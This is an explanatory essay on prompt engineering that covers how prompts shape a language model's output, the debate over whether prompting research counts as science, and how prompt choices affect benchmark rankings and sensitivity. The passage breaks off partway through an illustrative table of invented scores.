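# Prompt engineering: its scientific status and its part in language model capability gains

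## What prompt engineering is and what is disputed about it

Prompt engineering is the writing and testing of prompts, the text given to a language model, to get better output without changing the model. A prompt includes everything the model receives before it answers, such as instructions, solved examples, documents and earlier conversation. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the work as a loop of running a prompt on a set of inputs, scoring the outputs and changing the prompt. A prompting technique is a reusable way of writing prompts, such as giving solved examples or assigning the model a role. The survey lists 58 such techniques for text alone.

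### How a prompt acts on a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are learned during training. The function takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the longer string.

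The GPT-2 paper, by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the same rule gives:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training shapes the function p, which maps a prompt x to a probability distribution over possible answers. Prompt engineering is a search over x with p held fixed. Earlier systems often needed a separate component for each task. Radford and colleagues pointed out that a general system has to model p(output | input, task), and that the task can be written in plain language in the same string as the input.

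A setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so running two prompts once each can't show whether a difference in their answers is due to wording or chance.

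Here is one arithmetic question written in four ways.

| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 37 rolls. How many are left? |
| With two solved examples | A shop stocks 5 rows of 12 jars and 9 jars break. How many are left? 51. A coach buys 8 packs of 15 cones and loses 22 cones. How many are left? 98. A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 37 rolls. How many are left? |
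| With a role | You are a careful accountant. A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 37 rolls. How many are left? |
| With a request to reason first | A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 37 rolls. How many are left? Work through the problem step by step before you give the answer. |

The correct answer is 47 each time, but the four strings differ, so the model assigns "47" a different probability after each. The plain version is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no solved examples. The version with two solved examples is a few-shot prompt. In a commercial product, a role like the accountant's usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The last version is a request for written-out working, which is called a chain of thought.

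Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of one such change in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. They tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random two-digit additions with no examples in the prompt, then with one, then with fifty, and ran the same test on smaller models of the same design. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

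| Model size (weights) | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion (full GPT-3) | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

A single example raised the full model's score by almost 23 points. The 13-billion-weight model, in the middle row of the table, did worse with fifty examples than with one. So even on one of the simplest tasks in the paper, whether adding more examples helped depended on the model.

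Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. It depends on the model, the prompt and the rule for extracting an answer from the model's text, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) took the first number in the model's final reply as its answer. Their zero-shot score on one set of word problems was 17.7% or 22.7%, depending on the phrase they used to ask for that reply, and it rose to 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step".

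Modern models need less of this help because developers have trained some of it into the weights. After its first large training run, a model only continues text, and solved examples are a good way to show it what kind of continuation the user wants. Post-training is further training after that run, for example to make the model follow instructions. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), post-training on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot performance. Developers also train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which the fourth version of the baker question asks for in words.

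A model usually runs inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which is a program that supplies prompts, tools and memory and controls what happens next. The boundary between prompt and scaffold is hard to draw. Schulhoff and colleagues say a prompting technique can include branching logic and several prompts in sequence, and they treat agents (models that use tools such as a web browser or a calculator) as an extension of prompting. Under that definition, much software engineering counts as prompt engineering, and estimates of prompting's contribution will be larger than under a narrower one.

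### Revealing an ability and adding one

A better prompt can raise a model's score in two ways. It can draw out an ability the model already gained in training, which researchers call elicitation. It can also add something the model lacked, such as information from a pasted document or a tool like a calculator. Asking the model to reason first adds computing time, because the model runs again for each extra token, and later tokens can build on earlier ones.

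Examples in the prompt seem to have revealed an ability to add that GPT-3 already had. The full model got three quarters of the sums right with no examples, and the examples did not contain the answers to the test questions. The version with 125 million weights was given the same number of examples, but its accuracy stayed at 2%, which suggests it had little ability for them to reveal.

Other results are harder to classify. Brown and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to recover words with stray punctuation inserted between the letters. It got 8.3% right with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with a hundred. They took this as a sign that the model learns such tasks from the prompt, because puzzles this artificial probably don't occur in its training text. That is reasonable, but a model without post-training may also fail the zero-shot version because a bare instruction doesn't specify the task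 well enough. Elsewhere in the paper, they deliberately leave open whether the model learns a task from its prompt or recognizes one it has met in training. The usual name for the phenomenon, in-context learning, implies that the model learns, and Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading because the examples may only specify the task. On another puzzle, restoring words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below half a percent however many examples it got.

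Asking a model to reason before it answers adds computation, but the model can use that computation only if training has taught it how to carry out the steps.

This distinction affects what gets credit for a model's performance. If a prompt reveals an ability, training produced that ability, and earlier tests with a worse prompt underestimated it. If a prompt adds a document, a tool or extra computing time, part of the credit belongs to that addition. A rise in benchmark scores over several years can combine these effects with real improvement in the models, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

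### From "TL;DR:" to context engineering

The first well-known prompts were short hints. To get a summary out of GPT-2, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. The hint raised the model's average score for overlap with human-written summaries from 15.0 to 21.4. It triggered summary-like behavior, but the summaries still weren't good, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. For translation, they listed pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign and left the last pair unfinished, an early use of few-shot prompting, which later became a standard method.

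GPT-3 made the method systematic a year later, with typically 10 to 100 examples in each prompt, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. The term "prompt engineering" came slightly later, and Schulhoff and colleagues trace it to two papers from 2021. Research grew rapidly after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026) searched a large preprint server for the phrase and found 83 papers from 2022, 476 from 2023, 1,228 from 2024 and 2,086 from 2025. AI research as a whole also grew quickly in those years, so the counts overstate the growth in interest in prompting. They also don't measure the quality of the research, and Caut and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way of documenting or evaluating prompts.

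Meanwhile, developers began to add retrieved documents to prompts automatically, let models call tools, and run models in loops where each result becomes part of the next prompt. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a prompt as a specification for delegated work, with eight parts that include the goal, the constraints, the criteria for checking the result and the point at which a human should step in.

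Many developers now call this wider activity context engineering. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) uses the term for assembling everything that reaches the model besides the user's request: system prompt, memory, project files, and "skills", which are guides that the model loads when it needs them. The post is mostly about removing material. For its newest models, Anthropic cut over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, with no measurable loss on its own coding evaluations. It replaced a rule against writing comments in code by default with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

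Anthropic also reversed its advice on examples. Developers used to give the model examples of how to use each tool, but Anthropic found that these narrow what its new models try. This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how small a loss its evaluations could have detected. Still, the main discovery of the GPT-3 paper was the value of examples in the prompt, and six years later a leading developer was advising against them for one common use.

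### Two questions, and two views from July 2026

That reversal raises the first disputed question, which is whether prompt engineering produces findings that hold across models and tasks or mostly tricks tied to one setting. Critics have compared it to alchemy. The second question is how much of the rise in what language models can do came from prompting, as opposed to better training, more computing power or better software around the model. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because prompting could have raised scores a lot even if it is mostly unscientific tricks, or very little even if it has produced a few solid general findings.

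Practitioners still disagreed about the value of prompt engineering in the summer of 2026. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, played it down in an interview with Diana Hu of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, quoted at length in Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*. Cherny said that "prompt engineer" was a popular job title a year or so earlier, that "context engineer" then replaced it, and that such waves come and go. In his view, the skill that matters now is picking a task that seems slightly too hard and giving the model a way to check its own work. He said experienced programmers often fail because they dictate every step.

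Cherny's example was a request to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in another programming language. The prompt told the model to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and keep going until it had finished. According to 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview, Cherny also advises developers to delete their custom instructions every six months and restore an instruction only if the model repeatedly fails without it.

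Cherny rejects the "one weird trick" and the habit of over-specifying, although the headline presents his view as a dismissal of prompt engineering altogether. The desktop-app prompt sounds casual, but it contains a goal, a test and a stopping rule, which is a fair part of what Loweimi and colleagues ask for. Cherny also told Hu that users have to proceed empirically, by watching where the model struggles and then fixing that with better prompting, a skill or missing context. This is very close to the loop in *The Prompt Report*.

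Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, argued the same month that some people are much better prompters than others, mainly because they know the subject better. *LLMs reward expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) uses the example of a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a newly found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Tao writes short messages, pushes back when something looks more complicated than it should be, and almost never follows the model's suggestions about where to go next. The model's replies are also more concise than the ones Goedecke gets on mathematics, which Goedecke attributes to Tao's evident expertise. Goedecke thinks copying Tao's habits wouldn't help an amateur much, because they depend on understanding the mathematics.

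The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one conversation that Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, had with a model, and Goedecke's own experience with code. A proper test would give people of differing expertise the same model and the same problems. Goedecke also observes that Tao made several of the leaps himself. Those leaps went into the prompt, so at least some of what came out was Tao's addition. This is a difficulty for Goedecke's explanation that the information is already "in the model" and takes a very smart person to pull out.

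The two views conflict less than they seem to. Neither man believes in magic phrases, and their examples come from different kinds of work. A program can compare two screenshots, so the model can find its own errors and continue without an expert. There is no such automatic check for whether an explanation of a counterexample captures the central idea, so the user has to judge that and guide the model. But Cherny's view implies that the advantage of elaborate prompts over plain ones should shrink as models improve, while Goedecke's implies that the gap between experts and novices using the same model should persist.

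## The arguments over whether prompting can be a science

Cherny and Goedecke disagreed about what helps a user today. Researchers have argued separately about whether experiments with prompts can produce scientific knowledge. The fullest defense of the view that they can is *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), by Holtzman and Tan, computer scientists at the University of Chicago. They think that people who dismiss prompting as alchemy are confusing two activities that use the same tool.

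### The case for prompt science

Holtzman and Tan define prompting as giving a model natural-language input and observing its output, including the probabilities of different outputs. They define prompt engineering as optimizing a prompt for one specific model, task and dataset, often by brute-force search or with techniques that the engineer doesn't understand or try to understand. They define prompt science as using a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its outputs. Some of this work is exploratory, with researchers trying new prompts to find new behavior. The rest consists of formal studies that vary prompts in a structured way to test a hypothesis. Claims in prompt science have to be falsifiable, and Holtzman and Tan give the example that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on math benchmarks.

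On these definitions, prompt engineering is trivially not a science. It is harder to say how much of the published work on prompting is scientific, and one experiment can be both engineering and science. Kojima and colleagues added that phrase to raise a score, but they also made a claim that other people could test.

Holtzman and Tan mainly compare the study of prompting to behavioral science. If people met an intelligent alien species, they would learn things by playing card games with it that they could hardly learn by dissection. A language model is likewise a complex system that nobody designed in detail. In some ways it is easier to study than a person, because researchers can go back to the same model, change one detail of the experiment, remove nearly all the randomness and run many trials in parallel.

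Holtzman and Tan add that models don't have "observer effects", meaning that studying them doesn't change their behavior. This is true in the sense that a model without stored memory starts every run fresh. But in answer to a different objection, they argue that models pick up small cues about who is writing and in what setting. A prompt that reads like an exam question is such a cue, so the two claims are hard to reconcile.

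Their best example involves shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported surprising new abilities. McCoy and colleagues then used more careful prompting to show that some of these abilities were narrower than they looked. The model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. It also did much worse with unusual shifts than with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet. The second study corrected the first and suggested that the model's performance depended on how often each kind of problem appeared in its training data.

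Holtzman and Tan compare prompting with mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes. They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system does and why, what steps it follows, and how the hardware carries them out. Prompting is best for studying what a model does, interpretability is best for studying how the weights do it, and both can help explain the steps. Both are also experimental, since prompting researchers change the input and interpretability researchers change a component of the model. Prompting has the advantage of working on models of any size, while tracing the internals of a large model is still very hard.

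Holtzman and Tan concede more in the version published at the NeurIPS conference than in their preprint. They say that interpretability is clearly the better tool for working out an exact algorithm, and that prompting can't be used on models with little grasp of language. They also warn that researchers can easily fool themselves by confusing their own understanding of a word with the model's. This last concession matters most because it limits what a prompting result can explain.

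If adding "think step by step" to a prompt raises a model's score, the phrase had an effect, but several explanations of that effect usually remain open. People can easily assume that the model does what a human would do when given the same instruction, because they know what that would be.

Holtzman and Tan also say that prompting has low standing because once a prompting method proves useful, researchers rename it and stop counting it as prompting. Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts, and came to be called "inference-time compute" when developers trained models to do it. DSPy, a framework that optimizes prompts automatically, is advertised as "programming—not prompting". In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions. Its developers presented it as a training method, although it uses prompts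 to elicit the critiques.

In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) calls building, testing and maintaining prompts inside software "programmatic prompting". Dingler considers this an engineering discipline and prompt engineering only an "interaction technique".

Still, some of the new names mark real differences, such as the difference between asking a model to reason and training it to reason. The idea came from prompting experiments, but whatever training adds should be credited to the training. If everything that developed from a prompt counts as prompting, Holtzman and Tan's claim that prompting led to nearly every major capability becomes almost true by definition.

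### Three critics

One of the two complaints Morris (2024) makes in *Prompting Considered Harmful* is that prompting is a poor interface, which developers should phase out as quickly as possible. People in conversation ask for clarification and ignore small slips, whereas a change in spelling or punctuation can substantially alter a model's output. This complaint is about product design, so it could be correct even if prompting were an excellent research method.

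The other complaint is about research. Psychology has had a replication crisis, partly because of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Morris fears that AI research has an equivalent, "prompt-hacking", and lists three forms of it:

- trying dozens or hundreds of prompts without reporting the ones that failed
- not checking whether slight variations of the successful prompt change the result
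- not checking other models, other versions of the same model, or repeated runs

None of these requires bad intent. Morris gives no estimate of how common they are, and suggests replicating important results to find out.

*From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* (Shah, 2025) is mainly about researchers who use a model to label data, such as by sorting search queries by what the user wanted. A researcher who keeps rewriting the instructions until the labels look right may be putting their own expectations into the data. Shah wants scientific work to be well documented, verifiable, repeatable and free of individual bias, and thinks most prompt engineering falls short on at least one of these. Even complete documentation doesn't guarantee that the process will work as well on another model, or on the same model later.

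Shah calls the proposed remedy, which relies on several human assessors, "prompt science". Holtzman and Tan use the same term, but they mostly mean studying the model, while Shah mostly means using the model as a measuring instrument. Holtzman and Tan cite Shah as an ally, which is only partly fair because Shah's article calls prompt engineering dangerous for scientific research.

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, take the strongest position: their advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They coin the term "PARKing" for adjusting prompts to reach known outcomes, and argue that the problem is more fundamental than p-hacking. In their view, statistical tests are neutral tools whose misuse other researchers can uncover by redoing the analysis, but a language model has biases and randomness of its own, which remain even when the researcher follows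 every guideline.

That seems too strong. Researchers can check whether a model labels data well enough by comparing its labels with human ones, and in one of Shah's demonstrations three different models agreed well with human annotators. The objection is also weaker when researchers are studying the model itself. A theory about search users may be false even if a researcher adjusts a prompt until the labels support it, but if the researcher adjusts a prompt until a model solves new problems of some kind, the model can solve them with that prompt.

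### No formal theory, and brittle results

One common objection is that prompting has no mathematical theory. Holtzman and Tan reply that existing equations capture little of what models do, and that plant breeders developed systematic methods long before anyone understood genes. This shows that a field can progress without equations, but breeders who improved crops without knowing why were doing something close to what Holtzman and Tan call engineering. To count as science on their terms, prompting needs explanations, though these don't have to be mathematical. For example, the idea that a model handles common ciphers better than rare ones is an explanation in plain words that makes predictions.

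Critics also point out that prompts are brittle, since small changes in wording can have large effects. Holtzman and Tan answer that a model with little context must infer a lot from the prompt, including what sort of person wrote it. A comma that looks meaningless to a human might correlate with correct answers in the training data. They conclude that brittleness makes prompt engineering harder but makes the science of prompting more powerful, because it shows which factors influence a model.

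This hypothesis is reasonable and testable. If missing context causes the sensitivity, adding context should reduce it. Holtzman and Tan don't report such a test, and without one the explanation is too flexible, because anyone can invent a meaning for a comma after seeing the scores. The sensitivity also makes prompting studies harder to interpret. If a study compares two kinds of prompt using only one wording of each, the difference may come from the particular wordings chosen.

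### Hacked prompts and fair comparisons

Holtzman and Tan say critics of prompt-hacking are making a category error. They argue that a model gives answers only when combined with a prompt and a method of picking tokens, so researchers can evaluate only that combination. If a better prompt gives better results, the combination is capable of those results, just as a program's speed depends on the hardware it runs on. They see the real problem as "insufficient prompt optimization".

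They are right about what a score measures, but this doesn't answer Morris's complaint about unreported searches. If a researcher tries 200 prompts and publishes the best score, luck has probably inflated it, whether it measures the model alone or the model plus its prompt. More optimization can make this worse unless the researcher checks the winning prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in choosing it.

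If a score belongs to a model plus a prompt, as the reply holds, a gap between two models' scores may reflect the work that went into the prompts. For example, Google's report *Gemini* (2023) compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It listed 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using 32 sampled chains of thought per question, and a previously reported 86.4% for GPT-4, using five solved examples. It also gave scores for both models under matching methods, and which model scored higher depended on the method.

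*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows both cases, with scores in percent.

| Test and prompting method | Google model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five solved examples | Gemini Ultra: 83.7 | GPT-4: 86.4 |
| MMLU, 32 chains of thought | Gemini Ultra: 90.0 | GPT-4: 87.3 |
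| GSM8K, standard prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 84.0 | GPT-4o: 81.1 |
| GSM8K, each model's best of five methods | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 84.2 | GPT-4o: 90.7 |

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded to the Gemini report by working on GPT-4's prompts for the benchmarks Google had chosen. According to Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, the work took "just a couple of days".

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks. When each model got its best prompting method, the rankings changed on five of the benchmarks. Some changes were small. On one benchmark, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 points behind, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. o3 Mini remained the best model on average.

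In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found more reshuffling when they ran an automatic prompt optimizer separately for each of five models on eight datasets. The models' rankings before and after optimization had an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Ignoring ties, this means that on average about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order and four swapped. Some of the swaps may be due to chance, because the optimization wasn't repeated. The study also didn't test any recent reasoning models.

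Unequal effort on prompts can distort a ranking of models even when nobody intends it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the leaderboard.

Anyone who accepts Holtzman and Tan's reply therefore has to put equal effort into each model's prompts. It is fairer to optimize every model's prompts with the same method and the same number of attempts, using questions separate from the test questions, than to use one prompt for every model, because a single prompt may happen to suit one of them.

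### Carrying over to other models

The last objection is that findings about prompts apply only to the model they were found on. Holtzman and Tan reply that in-context learning, chain of thought and retrieval (adding relevant documents to the prompt) have worked across many families of large models. They add that testing a finding on other models helps separate fundamental capabilities from quirks.

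The evidence for transfer between models is much weaker for exact wordings than for broad methods. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects earlier results on this. In one, agreement between models on which prompts were best was only 0.238 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In another, the best templates didn't transfer even within a single model family. These results are compatible with Holtzman and Tan's reply, since a broad method can transfer even when its best wording doesn't.

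But even the broad methods have exceptions. Microsoft's *From Medprompt to o1* tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, mainly on medical problems. Including solved examples in the prompt made it do worse. With no special prompting, it still largely outperformed GPT-4 models using Medprompt, an elaborate combination of prompting techniques. These results come from one model, but Anthropic's later advice against examples of tool use also suggests that examples can hurt performance.

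Holtzman and Tan also chose most of their examples from successes, which weakens their evidence more generally. They list three lasting methods, but Schulhoff and colleagues counted 58 techniques, and the list doesn't show how the others fared. On whether prompting takes too much manual work, Holtzman and Tan admit that their view is hard to prove directly and offer the field's breakthroughs as evidence instead. Those breakthroughs could also have come from thousands of people trying things and remembering what worked.

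### Four criteria for the evidence

These arguments suggest four criteria for judging whether prompting research produces scientific knowledge. The criteria don't measure usefulness, since a prompt that works only with one company's model and documents may still be valuable to that company.

1. **A claim that can fail.** Holtzman and Tan require this themselves, but their own example is too loose. "Let's think step by step" might help one model and do nothing for another that already reasons by default. The claim needs to specify the models, the tasks and roughly how large the effect should be, or its defenders can dismiss any failure as irrelevant.
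2. **Transfer to new models and tasks.** A finding should hold beyond the setting where researchers discovered it. Models released after the claim are an especially good test, because nobody could have adjusted the prompt to suit them.
3. **An explanation that predicts.** It should say in advance where an effect will be strong, weak or absent. The training-data explanation of the cipher results does this, since it implies that other rare variants of familiar tasks should also cause trouble.
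4. **Results that build on one another.** Later researchers should be able to use a finding to design a new experiment, correct an earlier claim or improve how they train models. A longer catalog of techniques doesn't meet this criterion. Chain of thought is the strongest candidate, because a way of writing prompts led to a shorter instruction and then to a way of training models.

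## Why wording changes a model's answers, and by how much

A theory of prompting should predict when a change of wording will matter. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known one in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why solved examples in a prompt work, even though few documents in a model's training data look like a row of solved examples.

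### Guessing the task

Their example is a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although "a physicist" would also be good English. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that a model predicts text better if it can work out what kind of document it is in. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. They call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept, and treat the prompt as evidence about the concept:

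p(answer | prompt) = sum over all concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example changes the last factor according to Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two concepts, "give the nationality" with a starting probability of 10% and "give the occupation" with 90%, and each example in the prompt is six times as likely under the first. The probability of "give the nationality" then rises to 40% after one example, 80% after two and 96% after three.

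Xie and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified world where simple random processes generate all the text. Even there, prompts differ from ordinary text, since "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in a biography, and this mismatch acts as noise. If each example carries more information about the concept than noise, the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as examples are added. The researchers then trained small networks on such text and found that accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, and in some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few, as with GPT-3.

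This account predicts that wording should matter most when a prompt leaves the task unclear, and less as the prompt includes more examples and context. It also implies limits to what prompting can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) takes the same Bayesian view and works out which tasks a perfect prompt can handle and which require changing the weights.

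Some evidence supports the first prediction, which Holtzman and Tan's explanation of brittleness also requires. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found that solved examples made them less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Sensitivity was also lower in larger models, fine-tuned models, and dense models, in which every weight takes part in every prediction. Their measure tracks how combinations of input words influence the output, and it can change even when the answer stays the same. But examples also show the model which format to use, so the finding doesn't prove that they help by clarifying the task.

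Real language models are probably not strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes one objection to the Bayesian account, based on the martingale property. If a Bayesian forecaster gives a coin a 60% chance of heads on the next toss, its forecast for the toss after that, averaged over the possible results of the next toss, must also be 60%. Language models appear to violate this property. I'd expect the same of a network that only approximates Bayesian inference, and the looser claim that prompts help a model identify the task can still be true.

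### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples mainly identify the task, the answers in them may not need to be correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. A prompt for judging movie reviews, for example, would contain 16 reviews, each randomly labeled "positive" or "negative". They ran six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets.

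Randomly labeling the examples in the prompt lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still generally did better than with no examples. Even when every label was wrong, the MetaICL model kept 92% of the gain from examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was affected more and lost nearly 10 points in classification.

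Other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are available and how to lay them out.

This only partly fits the Bayesian account. In Xie and colleagues' proof, the inputs do matter in their own right, since longer inputs carry more information about the concept. But strict Bayesian inference would also treat a rave review labeled "negative" as evidence that the task isn't ordinary sentiment analysis, and such evidence had little effect on these models. Perhaps text with random labels is so rare in training data that the models still perform the familiar task.

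The result also covers a narrow range of tasks and models. Labels like "positive" and "negative" identify a task the model already knows. If a researcher invented a task with arbitrary labels, the model could learn the rule only from how inputs and labels were paired, so scrambling the pairs would have to lower its accuracy. The models tested were also small or old by current standards, and none had the post-training that chat models get. Within that range, Min and colleagues' account predicts that layout and the choice of labels can matter more than whether the examples are labeled correctly.

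### What no prompt can do

The accounts so far concern the information a prompt gives the model about the task. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked how a prompt can affect the model's internal computation.

Almost all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every token collects information from the tokens before it by taking a weighted average. The weights in this average, called attention, are different from the model's trained weights, and the model computes them afresh for each text. If token k gets a score sₖ, its share of the attention is

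exp(sₖ) / (sum of exp(s) over all the tokens)

Suppose three tokens of a question receive attention shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prompt placed before the question takes half of all the attention, the shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but their ratio is still 6 to 3 to 1. The layer's output becomes half its previous value plus a contribution from the prompt. Petrov and colleagues proved that context can shift the output in this way but can't change the relative attention within the content. This holds even for soft prompts, which are lists of numbers tuned by an optimizer and can express more than words can. They conclude that prompting can draw on skills a model already has, but don't expect it to teach tasks that require new attention patterns.

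My small calculation assumes fixed scores, which is correct only in the first layer. By the second layer, the prompt has altered the tokens' internal representations, so the scores can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that tuned prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, and more so as the prefixes grew longer. The prefixes still performed badly, so something other than rigid attention probably limited their performance.

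*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, August 2026) proves that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a very broad class if it gets the right soft prompt. This is an extreme case of a prompt adding an ability instead of revealing one, because the method builds the prompt by solving equations for the target function, and the network only reads out the result.

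Ordinary text is more limited. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, define a task as a finite list of questions and answers, and ask what a single text prompt can do for all of them. They proved that:

- for some lists of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can reach every possible set of answers through prompts of manageable length
- a prompt much shorter than the task will probably not rescue a model that fails without it
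- a prompt much longer than the task will probably make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length with the same last token
- finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds it in a reasonable time

These results mostly describe worst or typical cases in an idealized setting. People regularly get different answers to different questions about one long document, so the third result can't describe every long prompt. NP-hardness means that a failed search is weak evidence that no better prompt exists, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding a good one.

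### Repeating the whole prompt

The same architecture can make the order of a prompt matter, because a token can attend only to tokens that come before it. If a list comes first and the question about it second, the model has to process the entire list without any information from the question.

In the Google paper *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried pasting the whole prompt in twice as a remedy. Every token of the list in the second copy can then attend to the question in the first. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in ten settings each and told them not to reason first. Repetition significantly improved the score in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about three or four significant improvements and as many significant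 declines.

The paper's most quoted result is a rise in accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. It comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model, on a task that required giving the 25th name in a list of 50. Leviathan and colleagues designed this task to show the effect, so the result is weak evidence of the gains to expect in normal use. Gains on standard benchmarks were smaller.

The better evidence is that several of the explanation's predictions came true. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question than after it. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help, which rules out length as the cause. When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit nearly vanished, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model already repeats it. An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeated only the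 question in reading-comprehension prompts and found no effect. That is compatible with the explanation if the benefit comes from repeating the passage, but nobody seems to have directly compared repeating the question alone with repeating the passage as well.

### Separating wording from chance

Prompt sensitivity is the spread of a model's scores over prompts that have the same meaning. A common measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across a set of rewordings. There are more elaborate measures, such as the index in *POSIX* (2024). *POSIX* also criticizes the announcements of popular models for often omitting sensitivity analysis.

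But scores also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. Here are invented scores for two models on a 100-question test, with three wordings and four runs of each.

| Wording | Model M, four runs | Average | Model N, four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 76, 72, 74 | 73 | 70, 70, 71, 69 | 70 |
| B | 76, 70, 74, 72 | 73 | 76, 77, 75, 76 | 76 |
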